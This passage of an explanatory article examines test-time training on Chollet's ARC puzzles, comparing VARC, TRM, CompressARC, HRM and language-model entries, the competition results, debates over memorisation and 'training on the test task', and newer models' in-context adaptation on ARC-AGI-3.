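where $D$ is the number of demonstration pairs, $V$ the number of variants of each puzzle, and $P$ the number of times the network trains on each variant. The variants are rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies, plus the original. For a puzzle with three pairs, the high test-time budget is about 300,000 presentations, or 100,100 per pair. With 51 variants, the network meets each version of a pair nearly 2,000 times. With 1,001 variants, it meets each version 100 times.

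The researchers tested each network in 20 settings, combining four test-time budgets with five levels of pretraining. They pretrained only on the 1,302 demonstration pairs in ARC's training puzzles and left out the generated examples. The table gives the percentage of the 400 evaluation puzzles solved within two guesses, with VARC first and TRM second.

| Pretraining (variants, total presentations) | 5,100 per pair, 51 variants | 5,100 per pair, 1,001 variants | 100,100 per pair, 51 variants | 100,100 per pair, 1,001 variants |
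|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 / 2.4 | 16.1 / 1.9 | 34.4 / 10.4 | 35.5 / 19.6 |
| 51, 40 million | 34.9 / 28.0 | 32.4 / 29.6 | 39.4 / 33.0 | 39.3 / 33.4 |
| 51, 130 million | 34.3 / 29.0 | 33.1 / 31.4 | 40.0 / 33.4 | 36.8 / 37.5 |
| 1,001, 40 million | 28.8 / 28.0 | 28.6 / 28.8 | 35.8 / 33.8 | 35.1 / 34.6 |
| 1,001, 130 million | 29.8 / 31.9 | 30.1 / 32.3 | 32.4 / 35.1 | 33.8 / 35.8 |

More test-time training helped in every comparison. With the high budget, VARC takes about half an hour per puzzle on an A100 GPU, compared with two to three minutes with the low one. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

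Pretraining raised VARC's best score by only 4.5 points, from 35.5% to 40%, but nearly doubled TRM's, from 19.6% to 37.5%. How much a network can get from a few examples evidently depends on its design. VARC is built to treat a grid as a two-dimensional picture, which TRM may have to learn from data. VARC's gain was also small partly because the study allowed so little data. With generated examples, the original version had reached 54.5%.

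### One puzzle and nothing else

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, cut the data further. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and starts from random values on every puzzle. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition organisers' technical report, notes that it uses only gradient descent, with no branching search.

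The idea is to find the shortest description of the puzzle. The network turns random numbers $z$ into the whole set of grids, including the missing answer. Training minimises

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)+\text{cross-entropy on the known grids}.$$

The first term measures how much information about the puzzle the program has to store in $z$, whose distribution has a learned mean $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$. The cross-entropy measures how much more information the program would need to correct the network's errors. The loss has no term for the missing grid, but Liao and Gu expect the shortest description to fill it in correctly, because a rule that covers all the grids takes less space than a list of their contents.

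Liao and Gu give the example of a puzzle in which the colour of a box depends on which side of the grid it is on. Early in training, the network copied the dividing lines. By step 350, it was putting the right colours in the right boxes. Afterwards, they found a table in its learned $z$ linking four colours to four directions, so for this puzzle, at least, the network had formed something very like the rule.

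But they had built a great deal into the network by hand. Rotating, mirroring or recolouring its input changes its output in the same way, so it already has the symmetries that other methods teach by augmentation. Special layers let it perform particular operations, such as extending a line or shifting a shape by one square. The network could fill in gaps and connect dots, but it could not count, rotate a shape or repeat an operation many times. A standard image network under the same restrictions solved 0.75% of the puzzles, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because the standard network automatically failed every puzzle whose output differs in size from its input.

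### Three examples, or repetition and symmetry?

A sceptic could argue that these networks don't learn a rule from three examples alone, because they need up to 100,000 presentations of each example and a set of symmetries that people chose for them.

The weaker objection is that the network sees the same pairs repeatedly. Showing a pair again adds computation but no information about the puzzle, so on Chollet's measure the network's experience of the puzzle is still only three pairs. For a network that starts from random weights, those pairs are also the only source for the details of a particular rule.

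The symmetries do add information. Recolouring a puzzle trains the network to treat most rules as independent of particular colours, which is knowledge a person had to supply. Without augmentation, the language model solved 13 puzzles instead of 29. For TRM without pretraining, going from 51 variants to 1,001 at the high budget nearly doubled the score, with no increase in the number of presentations. VARC's score barely changed, possibly because VARC also shifts and rescales the grids during training. The budget study never ran test-time training on the original puzzle alone, so it cannot show how much repetition would help without the symmetries.

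Augmentation adds examples, but it can also change the rule. If coloured squares fall to the bottom of the original grid, they fall sideways in a copy rotated 90 degrees. VARC therefore gives each variant its own task token and trains on a family of related rules. The fairest description is that the model gets the particular rule from the three pairs, while much of what lets it infer a rule from so few examples comes from its designers.

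### Selecting a rule or acquiring one

A pretrained network might also solve a new puzzle by finding a rule it has already learned. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* by freezing VARC's network and training only the task token, which makes up less than 0.01% of the parameters. The token can then draw only on what the frozen network can already do.

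VARC solved 17.2% of the ARC evaluation puzzles when only the token could change, compared with 53.8% when the whole network could. Searching harder for a good token raised the first figure to about 20%. About a third of VARC's success may therefore come from selecting abilities it had before the test, but most of it needs changes to the network.

Results on simple artificial puzzles support the same conclusion. In one set, the rule moves a single coloured square by up to five places in each direction. The pretrained VARC solved 19.8% of these when only the token could change, and 100% when all its weights could change. The weight updates gave the network rules it could not carry out before, though they used ten demonstration pairs rather than three.

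The researchers also trained networks on some of these moves and tested the token on the others. It usually worked for moves that lay between familiar ones, provided the network had trained on at least two moves in the same row and two in the same column of the grid of possible moves. It did not work for moves beyond the familiar ones, so a network that could move a square one or three places to the right could not be made to move it four. This means that with fixed weights, the system interpolates among the rules it already has.

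One weakness of full test-time training is that the system can end up solving a familiar puzzle almost as if it were new. When Deliège and colleagues gave VARC puzzles from its own training set, full training brought the token back near its original value only 6.5% of the time, compared with 86.25% when they trained the token alone. Full training often leaves the token close to its random starting point and changes the rest of the network to solve the puzzle.

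### Does the rule work on other cases?

Most ARC puzzles have one test input, so a correct answer does not show whether the adapted network would handle another grid that follows the same rule. ConceptARC, a related collection, has three test inputs per puzzle. After full test-time training, VARC got 53.8% of the inputs right, but got all three right in only 32.5% of the puzzles.

If a puzzle's three answers succeeded or failed independently, the second figure would be about 16%. If the network always either had the rule or lacked it, the two figures would be equal. The actual second figure falls between these two predictions. VARC has a rule that works every time for some puzzles, but for many others it has something that works on only some grids.

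In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell set a broader test, in which a solver must write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs follow it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They tested five leading language models without test-time training. The models produced the correct output grid on 63% to 89% of ARC's training puzzles but passed all five parts of the test on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly made puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

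Passing five tests is harder than passing one, which accounts for some of the drop. But the models' answers were also inconsistent. When a model had written a correct program and then got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time on the ARC puzzles. A correct grid is therefore limited evidence that a system has a rule it can use in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell did not test VARC or any other system that updates its weights on the puzzle. VARC could not take the whole test because it produces grids, not programs.

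None of these studies reports a control with wrong demonstrations, in which a model trains on inputs paired with the outputs of other examples. It would matter little for VARC or CompressARC started from random weights, because the demonstrations are their only source for the rule. For Akyürek and colleagues' language model, it would show how much of the rise from 5 to 29 solved puzzles comes from the rule in the examples and how much from extra practice with the format.

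## What competition and leaderboard scores show, and how they are read

Most of the controlled experiments used public puzzles, so a model may already have been trained on them. ARC's competitions score entries on hidden puzzles, but the entries differ in model, training data and procedure all at once, which makes it harder to tell what produced a score.

### From 33% to 55.5%

A brute-force program search won the first competition, in 2020. It tried combinations of ready-made grid operations until one turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs, and it solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. No deep-learning entry passed 1%. By early 2024 the record had risen only to 33%, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025).

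The 33% score belonged to MindsAI, the team of Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who had brought test-time training to ARC in 2023. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes their method and cites the 2020 image paper as a forerunner. The method closely resembles the one that Akyürek and colleagues later analyzed part by part, except that it updates all the model's weights rather than only a small added set.

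During the five months of ARC Prize 2024, MindsAI raised its score to 55.5%, though Cole and Osman put their best result at 58%. The team was ineligible for a prize because it kept its code private, so first place went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. Like MindsAI, the ARChitects used test-time training. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters and favoured answers that stayed the same when the program rotated or recoloured the puzzle. The hidden set had only 100 puzzles, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and the two-point gap between the teams is weak evidence that either method was better.

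Chollet and colleagues also reported that no model predicting grids directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%, which they took as a sign that ordinary deep learning cannot generalise to novel tasks. But their own leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% with a plain prompt, though on a different set of puzzles, and one of Cole and Osman's models reached 18% on the hidden set by voting alone. Still, no fixed model came close to 50% by direct prediction in 2024. Test-time training does not account for all of the difference, because the organisers say the leading entries also combined direct prediction with program search.

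### What a hidden test set controls for

Each 2024 entry had to solve the 100 hidden puzzles without internet access in under 12 hours on a single graphics processor, which is about ten dollars' worth of computing. Entrants never had the answers to train on and could not pass the puzzles to a stronger commercial model. The computing limit also kept teams from raising their scores by spending more on search. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a system generating 100 million programs per puzzle could have reached 85%, the grand prize target, at a cost of millions of dollars.

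These scores do not control for what a model was trained on beforehand. Researchers at Cornell released 400,000 synthetic ARC-like puzzles, and a program called Re-ARC can generate unlimited new examples of the 400 public training puzzles. MindsAI pretrained its 2024 model on synthetic data and on the public evaluation set. The rules allowed this because the final score came from other puzzles. But Chollet designed ARC so that nobody could prepare for a particular puzzle in advance, and a model trained on more puzzles is more likely to have seen one similar to a hidden puzzle.

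The hidden set also had weaknesses. The organisers had used the same 100 puzzles in four competitions and reported around 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the contents. They also found that the 2020 entries had together solved 49 of the puzzles, all by some form of brute-force search. Programs could therefore solve about half the set without a neural network or any weight updates.

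ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles and uses separate hidden sets for scores during the contest and for the final results.

### Recombining old abilities or forming new ones

Chollet and colleagues think novel tasks require adaptation at test time, because a frozen model can only relate a new situation to those in its training data. But they do not rate test-time training very highly. In their view, a few gradient steps perform only a "shallow recombination" of the vast number of specialised functions in a pretrained network, whereas program search builds long combinations of a few general operations.

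Cole and Osman see test-time training as finally making full use of deep learning. Deep learning succeeded in vision and language by combining a network with an optimiser, the algorithm that updates the network's weights. A frozen network is the product of that process. They argue that if the network and optimiser together can form new abstractions during training, they can also do so during a test.

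Their example is a puzzle whose answer is the colour of the only line that doesn't cross another. A network might start with the wrong rule, that the thinnest line matters, and the first few examples might fit it. The network then processes every grid according to that rule and misses the crossings. Training on the demonstration pairs penalises the resulting wrong answers, and the updated network then processes all the grids again from the start.

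They also describe a more modest benefit of test-time training. A model sometimes has the right rule but gets a square or two wrong, and practice on the puzzle helps it apply the rule more precisely. ARC gives credit only for a perfect grid, so correcting those squares can turn a failure into a success without the model forming any new abstraction. The competition score does not distinguish these successes from ones that required a new abstraction.

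Cole and Osman's results on the hidden set show how much the benefit depends on earlier practice:

| Model | Fixed weights, one answer | Fixed weights, voting | Test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Medium, all of the training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

With fixed weights, the large model did best. Test-time training then added seven or eight points to the small and large models but 26 to the medium one. Because the medium model lies between the other two in size, its fuller training is more likely than its size to explain the larger gain. Cole and Osman call such pretraining indispensable. They deny that it merely leaks solutions, and suggest that it teaches useful habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every example.

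These numbers are consistent with both views. A model with more practice has more functions to recombine and a better basis for forming new ones. Neither side says how to measure whether a recombination is shallow. The experiments on VARC, the small vision network, come closer to a test. Changing the weights let the network make moves it could not make with frozen weights, which favours Cole and Osman on that point.

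### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters and a design inspired by the brain. It solved 41% of ARC's public evaluation puzzles, a high score for its size. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the design contributed little to this result, since an ordinary transformer of the same size, given the same training, came within about five points.

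When HRM answers, it receives only the test input and a puzzle identifier, not the demonstration pairs, so the rule must already be in its weights. Sapient therefore included the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles in the training data, along with those of 560 other puzzles. When ARC Prize left out the other 560, the score fell only to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from training on the evaluation puzzles themselves, and ARC Prize classed HRM as a kind of test-time training.

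The same dependence appears in TRM, the smaller network that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed from HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that a trained TRM solved nothing when it received a blank or random identifier instead of the correct one.

ARC Prize's wording supports either the view that HRM learned the rules or the view that it memorised the answers. Its summary attributes most of the performance to "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks", while the detailed analysis describes gradient descent as writing a program for each task into the weights. Tim Kellogg took the harsher view in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), concluding that the model "mostly just memorized answers".

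HRM cannot have memorised the answers, because its training data never contained the outputs for the test inputs. It had to store each puzzle's rule well enough to apply it to another grid. Kellogg's complaint is stronger if it means that HRM's abilities are narrow. HRM cannot solve a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples, and ARC Prize also doubts that HRM's approach will generalise.

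ARC Prize then ran HRM on 100 puzzles from its semi-private set, which it does not publish but shows to commercial models during testing. HRM solved 32%, whereas ARC Prize had expected 10% or less if Sapient had merely tuned the system to the public puzzles. Because HRM needs to train on each puzzle it answers, this run included training on the new puzzles' demonstration pairs. The 32% is therefore a score for training and answering together, rather than for a finished model.

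HRM had still trained on 400 puzzles together, so it could have carried something over from one to another. ARC Prize guessed that training on each puzzle alone would lower the score to about 21%, the level of CompressARC. It did not test this, but the later budget study gives the guess some support, since TRM without pretraining solved at most 19.6% there.

### Training on the test, and training for it

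"Test data" in ARC can mean a puzzle's demonstration pairs or its hidden output. Training on the pairs is fair because they are part of the question, and human solvers study them too. An interviewee in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* explains that the solver learns a "mini skill" from each puzzle and then has to demonstrate it. A system trained on the hidden output could reproduce the answer without having any rule, so its score would be worthless.

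Practice on similar puzzles is harder to judge. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the general problem "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks while preparing a model for it. They do not consider this malpractice, but they show that it can badly distort comparisons. Moritz Hardt also co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced test-time training.

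One study compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023 on two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant material, and the gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The newer models seem to have owed most of their lead to better preparation for these kinds of question.

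Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for language models is to give them all the same practice before comparing them.

Their argument also applies to Chollet's puzzles, although their study does not cover them. (One of the study's benchmarks is also called ARC, but it is an unrelated set of school questions.) When two teams pretrain on different collections of synthetic puzzles, the difference in their scores is weak evidence of whose method of adaptation is better. In the budget study of VARC and TRM, for example, VARC's best score without pretraining was 16 points higher than TRM's, but the gap was 2.5 points when each had its most favourable pretraining.

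The argument is much weaker against a before-and-after comparison of one model. Cole and Osman's medium model scored 13 before test-time training and 39 after, with the same earlier practice in both cases. That practice helps explain why test-time training worked so well, but it did not produce the higher score on its own.

### Similar scores without test-time training

By the end of 2024, another method had matched test-time training. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a system by Jeremy Berman that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the demonstration pairs, and had the model write variations on the most successful ones, producing up to 500 programs per puzzle. The system solved 53.6% of the 100 semi-private puzzles, compared with 14% for Claude alone and 47.5% for the entry built around Akyürek and colleagues' test-time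 training.

Berman's procedure revises programs and prompts without training the model. The two systems reached similar scores by adapting in different ways, so we cannot tell from an ARC score alone whether a system has updated its weights.

Days later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outscored them both. It scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's announcement (quoted in Willison, 2024). The announcement also says that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

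Test-time training still led the competition in 2025. A team called NVARC won on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, using a system that built on the ARChitects' work from the year before and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. MindsAI came third with 12.6%. Entrants again worked under a tight limit, and NVARC spent about 20 cents per puzzle. Outside the competition, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for the best commercial model of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A program that made Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle. The difference in spending makes a direct comparison unfair, but the highest scores no longer came from test-time training.

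The gap has since become very large. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. All three scored 98.5% on the original ARC.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The 2026 competition also uses these games. One of the three winners of its first milestone prize built on an ARC Prize template for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available language model.

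### What the newest models change during a test

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what a model can retain from one move to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the score tripled when the company ran the model in a setup that kept its reasoning and summarised older material.

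ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. For its successor, GPT-6.2, ARC Prize's results table lists a single score of 100% and does not name the setup.

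Everything ARC Prize describes happens in the model's notes and stored reasoning, although it does not state outright that the weights stay fixed during a game. GPT-6 Astra recorded positions, rules and the next steps of its plan in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. Its score rose 37 points when it could keep more of its earlier reasoning, and neither setup included a training step. This is very probably in-context learning, and if so, near-perfect scores on ARC do not require weight updates.

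The result is impressive by Chollet's standard of efficient skill acquisition. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not consider the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed mechanics and clear goals.

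In later statements, Chollet allows for adaptation without weight updates. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he uses "test-time adaptation" for any method by which a model modifies its own state for a new problem, including writing programs and composing chains of reasoning. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and the other organisers group these methods with test-time training as "refinement loops", which use feedback to improve a candidate solution step by step. The candidate is the set of weights in test-time training and a text in a reasoning model.

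The same January 2026 report credits reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems. It adds that this ability still depends on how well a model's training covered the general area, and that models' knowledge may now include ARC. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, correctly translated the digits in a puzzle into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers suspect that such familiarity raises scores on the first two versions of the benchmark, but they cannot say by how much.

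Chollet's plan for a general learner is a system that searches for a program to solve each new problem and adds any useful abstraction it discovers to a permanent library, so that later problems become easier. Neither approach builds such a library on these tests. The ARChitects' method makes a separate variant of the model for each puzzle, and GPT-6 Astra's notes last only for the game in which it writes them.
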